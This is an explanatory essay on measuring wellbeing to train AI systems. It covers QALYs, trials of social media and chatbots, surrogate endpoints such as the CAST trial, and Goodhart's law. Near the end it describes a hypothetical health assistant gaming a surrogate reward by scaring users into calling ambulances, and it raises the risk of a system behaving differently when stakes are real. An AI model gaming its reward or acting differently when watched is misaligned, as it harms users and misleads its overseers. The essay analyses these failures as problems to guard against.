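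According to desire theories, a person's life goes well if they get what they want. Someone on the experience machine who wants to write a novel doesn't get their wish, because they only seem to write one. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes an addictive drug, always available, that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for another dose every morning. Suppose the wish not to be an addict has strength 100 and each morning's desire has strength 10. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, the addict is better off from the eleventh morning on. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. Hedonism and objective list theories don't imply that the addict is better off. An AI system that added up satisfied requests would treat the addiction as a success. To avoid this,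 it would need to ask people what kind of life they want.

On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The list might include knowledge, friendship and developing one's abilities, and might count deception and manipulation as bad. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. On a desire theory, counting grass is the best life for her, and the same is true on hedonism if she enjoys it enough. A list theorist can say that she is missing out on other goods. Critics find this elitist, and some philosophers compromise by counting items on the list only when the person also wants or enjoys them. An AI system built on an objective list theory would have to track things like a user's friendships and whether anyone was deceiving them.

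Economists mostly settled on desires as their account of wellbeing because pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices are easy to observe. Training on human comparisons is attractive for the same reason. But being content with a choice doesn't prove it was the better one. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, knowing that he would regret neither. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. Similarly, a user who is happy with an assistant's advice might have been much happier with different advice.

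### Asking people how they feel

Life-satisfaction questions ask people to rate their life as a whole, often from 0 to 10. A one-point rise for one person for one year is called a WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year). *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that anyone who equates wellbeing with life satisfaction really holds a global desire theory. Life-satisfaction questions let people decide what matters in their own lives, but they are so broad that one conversation with a chatbot will seldom change the answer.

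Repeated mood sampling is closer to hedonism. Researchers ask people how they feel at many moments and average the replies. In a Facebook experiment published in 2020, for example, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues sent participants text messages asking about their happiness, main emotion and loneliness. This avoids relying on memory, but it can easily miss short, severe episodes. Suppose someone awake for 16 hours a day answers three messages a day for four weeks and has one hour-long panic attack. The chance that any message arrives during the attack is about 17%.

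Both methods also lose people who die or become too ill to reply, so an average of the remaining answers leaves out the worst outcomes.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists include death by combining length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains how this works at NICE, the body that recommends which treatments Britain's National Health Service should fund:

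1. Patients rate their problems from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The answers can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 different states of health.
2. A "value set", based on how the public values these states, converts the five answers into one number. Full health is 1, a state as bad as being dead is 0, and worse states are negative.
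3. Multiplying that number by the years spent in the state gives the QALYs.

In POST's example, a woman would live for three years at a quality of life of 0.61 without treatment, which is 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, she would live for five years at 0.97, which is 4.85 QALYs, so the treatment adds 3.02 QALYs.

QALYs make it possible to compare a small common benefit with a large rare one. Suppose treatment A improves every patient's quality of life by 0.02 for a year. Treatment B averts one death per 1,000 patients, which gives that patient 40 more years at a quality of 0.8, and does nothing for the rest. For every 1,000 patients,

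A: 1,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 20 QALYs

B: 1 × 40 × 0.8 = 32 QALYs

Treatment B is better, but a learner that sees only 100 patients has a 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% chance of missing the averted death. Even this understates the problem, because a learner can detect an averted death only as a lower death rate than in a comparison group. If B reduces deaths from 3 per 1,000 to 2, a trial needs about 39,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting A's benefit takes about 1,600 per group if patients' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

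The result also depends on choices that patient data can't settle. If each future year counts 3.5% less than the one before, B's 32 QALYs fall to about 18 and A ranks higher.

The value set matters as well. In August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would adopt a new one, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) by the ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's trade body. NICE had already published estimates of how the change would affect past decisions. With patients' health unchanged, the median QALY gain from cancer medicines rose by 13.7%. For medicines that treat other conditions without extending life, such as migraine and psoriasis drugs, it fell by 37%, although this figure comes from only ten appraisals. A 37% fall would reduce treatment A's benefit from 20 QALYs to 12.6.

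### What happens when people stop using Facebook

Trials can show whether a product improves wellbeing on average, but they have to be large. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment about 20 times the size of the one published in 2020. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

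Deactivating Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations. Deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes measured. For comparison, psychological interventions in an earlier review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average. People spent most of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment mainly compared using Facebook and Instagram with using other apps.

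Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data with standard methods that don't use the random assignment. The results were biased in unpredictable directions, which is a bad sign for any system that tries to learn about wellbeing from usage records.

Detecting an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations takes about 4,400 people in each of two equal groups. Detecting rare harms takes far more people. If a product made 1 user in 1,000 worse off by 5 standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 630,000 people per group to detect the change.

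### Trials of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of ChatGPT that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Everyone was supposed to chat for at least five minutes a day.

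People who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after allowing for their answers at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the trial. The trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out other causes for these changes, such as holidays or the season.

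The random assignment gives clearer evidence about conversation topics. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, after adjusting for time spent. Combining these results into a single wellbeing score would require deciding how to weigh loneliness against emotional dependence.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a friendlier chatbot is better for people. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with a language model every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions were cold and formal, while others sought a relationship by joking, showing emotion and confiding in the user. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding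 ones.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session (0 to 100) | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session (0 to 100) | +4 |
| Mood after a conversation (percentage points) | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

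The choice of account matters in practice here. The friendlier chatbot improved people's mood for a while and made them want more AI companionship, but it didn't measurably reduce loneliness or improve their social connections. Kirk and colleagues conclude that preferences from single conversations, the usual training data, overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

The averages also hid differences between people. In questionnaires, about 23% of participants reported liking the model less over time but feeling sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues treat this trend as a possible sign of dependency, though it is not a diagnosis of addiction. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

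Advice can be popular without doing much good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships and the rest about hobbies. Of those who discussed personal problems, 75% later said they had followed the advice. Yet two to three weeks after the conversation, this group's wellbeing was no better than the hobby group's.

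The trial also shows why experiments seldom measure rare harms. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to block dangerous advice, and estimated that 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. Blocking those messages protected participants, but it also meant the trial couldn't measure how such advice would have affected them.

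Some products designed for mental health have had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app. Loneliness fell in both groups over a semester, but it fell faster among people with the app, whose resilience also improved. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Average symptoms fell substantially within ten weeks, although 57% of participants didn't respond to treatment. The study had no comparison group, and people who seek help at a bad time often improve anyway.

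The effects of years of use are still largely unknown. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained use of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities, for companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. That study was observational, so like the results on heavy ChatGPT use, it can't establish cause and effect. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) adds that questions about loneliness could miss a slow loss of social skills, because someone who sees fewer people may not feel lonely until much later.

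### How often conversations show signs of an emergency

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of serious mental health problems. The categories overlap.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
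| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A small percentage of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million users. If that many people used ChatGPT in a week, about 560,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At the same rate, only one or two people in a trial of 981 would show such signs of suicidal planning in a given week. These estimates are based on what people write, so they don't show what happened to these users or whether ChatGPT affected them.

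OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. If the false-alarm rate is 1.01% instead of 1%, the detector flags another 100 messages, as many as there are real cases. A developer who trained a model on all the flagged messages would be using mostly ordinary conversations.

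Human judgement is also uncertain in these cases. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. On more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, automated graders scored the updated GPT-5 as following the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the tests focus on cases where existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. Choosing cases this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it probably exaggerates the improvement. If some of the old model's failures were due to chance, that model would also do better if tested again.

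Some alleged failures have led to lawsuits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI misleadingly presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on policies for all AI companies.

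### What benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks of wellbeing and health behaviour score a model's response rather than its effect on the reader. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores each response using a list of weighted questions. A response earns 1 point for considering long-term effects and 0.25 for being concise, and loses 100 for promoting harmful behaviour. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, that penalty averages 0.01 points per response, so making every response concise would gain 25 times as much as eliminating the harmful ones. HealthBench, the set of medical questions used to test RVPO, also scores answers against written criteria.

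Using expert judges doesn't remove this limitation. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on the online forum Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. But nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked.

| Study or test | Who judges | Period | Does it observe outcomes for users? |
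|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* | Graders with a weighted list of questions | One response | No |
| OpenAI's mental health tests | Clinicians and automated graders | One response or conversation | No |
| *When AI Gives Advice* | Experts | One piece of advice | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Users | Two to three weeks | Yes, as reported by users |
| Fang and colleagues | Users | Four weeks | Yes, as reported by users |
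| Kirk and colleagues | Users | Four weeks | Mostly as reported by users |
| Hull and colleagues | Mainly users | Up to 12 months | Yes, but without a comparison group |

The quick tests can score thousands of responses a day, which makes them convenient for training. The trials come closer to measuring wellbeing, but each takes weeks and yields only a few average differences between groups. Those differences can show that a model's general style is a mistake, but they can't provide a reliable reward for each of its answers.

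### Thick models of value

Any single score of wellbeing is also subject to Goodhart's law. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes the same problem in schools, where political pressure to raise test scores narrows the debate and people stop discussing whether children are becoming creative or well-rounded. On social media, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in the recommender, "daily active users" in the company's reports and "quarterly revenue" in the market.

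*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes replacing bare preferences with "thick models of value", which represent why something matters to people as well as what they choose. Such models should distinguish lasting values from addictions and fads, represent norms that people share, and apply values sensibly in new situations. If someone asks about their health, an assistant might find out that they want "vitality and joy" and not simply the longest possible life. That person might reasonably prefer a treatment that offers fewer quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) than the alternative. Reasons could also help with rare events. If someone has told an assistant that they care about their health so they can be there for their children, the assistant could roughly infer what they would want in an emergency they have never discussed.

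The proposal doesn't yet explain how to turn such reasons into the number that reinforcement learning needs. Lazar and colleagues explain that large platforms already combine several measures, but typically reduce them to a single score for ranking posts, a weighted sum of predicted engagement, survey answers and policy scores.

NICE offers a partial model because it uses a single measure, the QALY, but adjusts it openly. POST reports complaints that QALYs can disadvantage older and disabled people and may not fully capture mental health. NICE multiplies the benefits of treating severe illnesses by 1.2 or 1.7. It also accepts costs of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for very rare diseases, compared with the usual £25,000 to £35,000. These adjustments are controversial, but patients and companies can see them and argue for different ones.

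An AI developer could also publish its weights and keep some measures out of training as a check. For example, it might train a chatbot on users' ratings and separately track their loneliness, time with friends and emergency hospital visits. If ratings rose while time with friends fell, the developer would have a reason to stop and investigate. Hospital visits would be the slowest check, because they are rare and often come long after the conversation that contributed to them.

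## Can early measurements stand in for late or rare outcomes?

Medical researchers who can't wait for rare or late events often measure something earlier or more frequent instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a surrogate. A trial that uses a good surrogate can finish years sooner and need thousands fewer patients, but a bad surrogate can make a deadly treatment look successful.

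Measuring a surrogate can greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs. The life-saving treatment in the QALY example needed a trial with about 39,000 patients in each group. If the same treatment lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15, a trial needs only about 140 per group to detect that change. Similarly, a surrogate gives a learning system a frequent reward in place of a sparse or delayed one.

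*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of a drug to prevent prostate cancer. Detecting a reduction in symptoms or deaths could have required more than 50,000 participants. Looking for cancer in biopsies instead cut that number to a third. But about 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, and only 9% ever develop symptoms, so the drug could reduce positive biopsies without preventing any illness.

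### When is a surrogate valid?

A measurement can predict an outcome well and still be a poor surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter test. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The surrogate must also help predict the outcome. If two drugs both lower patients' blood pressure to 130, but patients on one die more often, blood pressure fails the test for comparing those drugs.

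The criterion applies only to the treatments being compared. Prentice points out that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet the criterion. In one large trial, a programme improved people's blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol, but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected.

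A small causal diagram shows how a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome:

treatment → lower blood pressure → fewer deaths

treatment → damage to another organ → more deaths

Only the upper path passes through the surrogate, blood pressure. If the upper path prevents 4 deaths per 1,000 patients and the lower path causes 6, the drug causes a net 2 deaths per 1,000, even though it lowers blood pressure as intended and lower blood pressure prevents deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this kind of reversal the "surrogate paradox". Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects like the lower path the most important reason surrogates fail.

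The statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested checking for two other causes, according to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. One is confounding, where something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning them won't prevent it. The other is that the treatment may improve the surrogate in people whose health doesn't depend on it, but not in those whose health does. Suppose a drug improves the surrogate by 1 point in 90 people whose health doesn't depend on it, and worsens it by 5 points in 10 people whose health does. The average improves by 0.4 points, although the drug helps nobody and harms 10 people.

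### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, people often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets report that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart problems. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

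Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed abnormal heart rhythms effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved encainide and flecainide for patients with dangerous or troublesome rhythms, but doctors also gave them to people with milder ones. Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

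The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the drugs actually prevented deaths. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the design:

1. Researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.
2. They gave each patient one or more of the drugs to find one that suppressed the extra beats. This worked for 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients.
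3. They randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to keep taking an active drug or switch to a placebo.

The trial therefore included only patients in whom the surrogate had already improved. In April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial, its safety board found far more deaths among those taking encainide or flecainide, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The last row of the table gives the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch.

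| Result | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, first report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause, first report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from any cause, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

According to the final figures, the drugs caused about one extra death per 21 patients over ten months. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected one or two deaths with the drugs and perhaps one without them, a difference too small to notice. But the improvement in heart rhythm was visible on every patient's recording.

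A second trial continued with moricizine. It also stopped early, because deaths rose during the first 14 days of treatment (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II*, 2010).

Nobody knew exactly why the drugs killed people. Maloney notes that drugs of this type can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, so they may have caused deaths directly. Surrogates can also make a good treatment look worse than it is. Beta blockers, another type of heart drug, improved survival in similar patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

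*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's results from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

Other surrogates, such as cholesterol, have a mixed record. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials in which cholesterol-lowering treatments reduced deaths from coronary heart disease by 9% but increased deaths from other causes by 24%, leaving total deaths 1% higher. But in a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

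### Combining several early measurements

One measurement may miss some of the paths from a treatment to its outcome, but several together may cover most of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine early measurements as follows:

1. Find records of people whose early measurements and long-term outcomes are both known.
2. Use those records to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measurements and people's background characteristics.
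3. Run an experiment and take the same early measurements in the treated and untreated groups.
4. Use the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
5. Subtract the untreated group's average prediction from the treated group's.

In the simplest case, with two early measurements and a linear model, the estimate is

long-term effect = b₁ × (effect on measurement 1) + b₂ × (effect on measurement 2)

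where b₁ and b₂ come from the older records.

The method rests on three assumptions. Treatment must be random, or as good as random once the analysis allows for background characteristics. The early measurements must together meet Prentice's criterion, and they must predict the outcome in the same way in the older records as in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job assistance programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the long-term Riverside results and tried to predict them from early results, using a model fitted to data on 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares the index with the simpler assumption that the average effect so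 far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate close to the nine-year result, while the simpler method's estimate was nearly twice as high because the programme's benefits faded. But with only one quarter of data, the index did worse than the simpler method. Athey and colleagues knew six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year results. They propose building a library of indices that have worked in past studies, so that later researchers don't have to guess.

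The index did well even though one of its assumptions failed. Among people with similar backgrounds and early results, long-term employment was about 1 percentage point lower in Riverside than in the other places, a small but statistically significant difference.

For rare disasters, a more serious problem is that the early measurements may miss a path to the outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if Prentice's criterion may fail and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the early data are compatible with a long-term effect of any size. If researchers know that the treatment's direct effect, the part that bypasses the surrogates, is no larger than some number c, the error from this source is at most c. But the developer of the health assistant would need to know c in advance and couldn't learn it from the satisfaction score. If that score misses the critical error, it leaves out an average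 loss of 5 units per conversation.

### Predicting long-term satisfaction

Online platforms routinely use surrogates because most of their experiments last days or weeks, but they care about results months later. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical task is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months.

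The participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction, and that the short-term version of the target measurement is often hard to beat as a stand-in for the long-term one. At Netflix, launch decisions based on two weeks of data matched decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. That figure is high partly because most changes have no clear effect either way. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that about 79% of the two-month results weren't statistically significant, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed at least that often. Of the changes that a surrogate index would have launched, 79% also passed the two-month test. The index would have launched 65% of all the changes that passed.

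The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. In two cases, a short experiment would have favoured the worse content. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users had the ranking penalties for clickbait and other low-quality material removed from their feeds. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

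Confounding is also a problem for models trained on ordinary usage records. People with plenty of free time use a platform more this week and are more likely to still be using it next year, but a change that increases use this week doesn't give anyone more free time, so it may not make them stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such a change could even drive users away. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from usage records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

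A surrogate index can still work better than a raw short-term measurement. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company wanted to target customers to increase its revenue over 18 months. Targeting based on the index increased long-term revenue, while targeting based on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) recommends new items with little history, and it uses early signals more cautiously, as imperfect evidence about a delayed reward.

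Continued use is itself only a proxy for satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) explains that many systems infer satisfaction from viewing time or likes, which are plentiful but indirect. Questionnaires measure satisfaction more accurately, but few users answer them.

### Learning to treat sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what happens when a learning system uses the real outcome instead of a surrogate. Komorowski and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a system on the records of intensive care patients. It works as follows:

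1. Sort patients' vital signs and laboratory results into 750 typical states.
2. Sort treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.
3. Estimate from the records how each treatment changes a patient's state.
4. Score each patient's course of treatment between −100 and +100, according to whether the patient is still alive after 90 days.
5. Calculate which treatment gives the best expected score in each state.

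Survival is a reasonable reward because patients care about it, but it is sparse and late, with one score for all the decisions in a patient's stay. Researchers also can't safely test a new treatment policy on patients, so they have to judge it from the records of patients whose doctors weren't following it.

Such records contain few examples of what the system recommends. Suppose a patient's treatment involves 15 decisions, and doctors make the recommended choice half the time, independently at each step. Only about 1 patient in 33,000 would receive the recommended treatment throughout. Importance sampling can give extra weight to patients whose treatment came close, but a handful of them may determine the result.

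*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) identifies a deeper problem. Doctors treat the sickest patients differently, for reasons that the records don't fully capture. Suppose half of the patients are sicker in a way that the records don't show. A high dose reduces their risk of death from 40% to 30%, and the other patients' risk from 10% to 7.5%. Doctors give the high dose to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others. In the records, 25.5% of patients on the high dose die, compared with 16% of those on the low dose. A learner would wrongly conclude that the high dose raises the risk of death, and more records of the same kind would only make it more confident.

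Soon after the AI Clinician was published, Jeter and colleagues questioned its claims and complained that medical machine learning received too little oversight (*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). The following month, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published further details of their method (*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes another criticism, that the system's advice often departs from doctors' best understanding. That alone doesn't make the advice wrong, but it makes the lack of a direct test more worrying.

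Later researchers have added rewards during treatment. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares a reward for survival alone, a reward based on organ failure and metabolic problems, and a reward learned from clinical narratives. It trains every policy with the same algorithm, so any differences come from the reward. *medR* (2026) builds its rewards from potential functions, which in their standard form leave the best policy unchanged. Other intermediate rewards are surrogates and can fail as other surrogates do. For example, if a reward counted higher blood pressure as progress, a policy could earn it by giving large doses of vasopressors, whether or not the patient survived.

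Evaluation has improved less than the rewards. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) judges its policy partly by how often it agrees with doctors, because the researchers don't test it on live patients. Agreement is also a surrogate, and a system that copied doctors exactly would get a perfect score without saving more patients than they do. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, still calls for tests on new patients before hospitals use such systems. *The Evidence Ladder* adds that systems should have stronger evidence behind them when their actions are more immediate and irreversible.

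### Why surrogates fail under optimisation

Goodhart's law applies even to a surrogate that has predicted an outcome well for years. Part of the problem is that the best-scoring option usually does worse than its score suggests. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 changes whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the surrogate measures each with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1 unit. If both follow a normal distribution, the change with the best score will appear to be about 4.6 units better than average but will really be about 2.3 units better. The developer still gains, but errors with a heavy tail could eliminate that gain.

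The greater danger is that training produces policies that raise the surrogate in new ways. Prentice's criterion covers only the treatments being compared, and every new policy is in effect a new treatment. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification every seventh day, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer indicate that people like the service.

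The health assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose that in past conversations, users with chest pain who called an ambulance were more likely to survive. The developer can count these calls within minutes, so uses them as the reward. The assistant can earn it by recognising heart attacks, but also by frightening people with indigestion into calling. Over 10,000 conversations, sending an ambulance to the one critical user prevents 50,000 units of harm. If the assistant also sends one to 1 in 20 of the others, at 100 units of harm each, the total harm is about 50,000 units, which cancels the benefit, but the reward keeps rising well past that point as the assistant sends more ambulances.

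Past experiments may give little warning of such failures. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms usually end obviously bad experiments early, so they have less long-term evidence about harmful changes than helpful ones. The workshop's main advice was to keep running some long experiments, since even a few can reveal that a surrogate has stopped working. This advice suits outcomes that are late but common, such as whether people still use a service after six months. If the outcome is also rare, each check needs many people as well as a long wait, and the developer may have replaced the system several times before the result arrives.

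## Can an AI learn from low-stakes cases how to act in high-stakes ones?

A developer who can't wait for rare outcomes and doesn't trust a surrogate can train the system on everyday cases and hope that good behaviour carries over to high-stakes ones. Experiments suggest that it carries over partly and unevenly.

### The variance of value

One argument for pessimism concerns the variance of value, or how much the outcome can differ depending on what the system does. Suppose that a developer knows people's utility function exactly, can calculate it for any outcome, and uses it as the reward. This removes most of the problems with feedback discussed so far. Even then, training by example works only if at least one of these conditions holds:

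1. The system generalises correctly from small stakes to large ones.
2. Training includes imitations of large-stakes decisions that are close enough to the real thing.
3. Training includes real large-stakes decisions.

Training a system on real high-stakes decisions risks the large losses that the training is meant to prevent, because a system that is still learning makes mistakes. Imitations of these decisions become less convincing as systems get better at spotting them. Generalisation from low-stakes cases should improve as systems become more capable, but current algorithms may not extrapolate far enough. If all three approaches fail, the developer can't safely train a system for decisions that affect the whole world.

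The argument is weaker for smaller disasters, such as heart attacks. Hospitals keep records of how these turn out, and a typed conversation about chest pain is easy to imitate. The difficult cases are those that have not been recorded and cannot be staged convincingly.

### Values outside the training range

The doubt about generalisation is partly technical. Many reinforcement learning methods use a neural network as the value function, and a network that has only learned to predict small values can't be expected to predict values orders of magnitude larger. *Reward Function Design* makes the related point that a trained value function approximates the true reward in familiar situations but diverges from it in unfamiliar ones, which a system that invents new plans is bound to consider.

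Suppose the health assistant's network never predicts a loss greater than 1,000 units. A missed heart attack does 50,000 units of harm and a needless ambulance does 100, so the assistant should call an ambulance whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 500. But the network puts the harm of a missed heart attack at only 1,000 units, so the assistant waits until the chance is above 1 in 10. It would tell a user with a 1% risk to take an antacid.

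This objection applies less to a language model that reasons in words, because it can multiply a probability by a loss of any size. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) finds that newer models choose between gambles more consistently than older ones, apparently because they calculate the expected value more often. A model can still get the expected value wrong if it uses the wrong figure for the loss.

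### Convincing imitations

An imitation of a high-stakes case can be useful for training even if the system recognises that it isn't real. Pilots know that a flight simulator isn't a plane, but they learn from it because they want to land safely in both. The training fails if the system has a reason to behave differently when the stakes are real, and a developer may not be able to tell whether it has such a reason.

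### What language models know about people's values

The main reply to the pessimistic argument is that a language model's training text already covers high-stakes cases. The text describes what people value in a vast range of situations, and fiction in particular includes many extreme ones that seldom occur in real life. Later training then only has to make the model act on those values, not teach it what they are.

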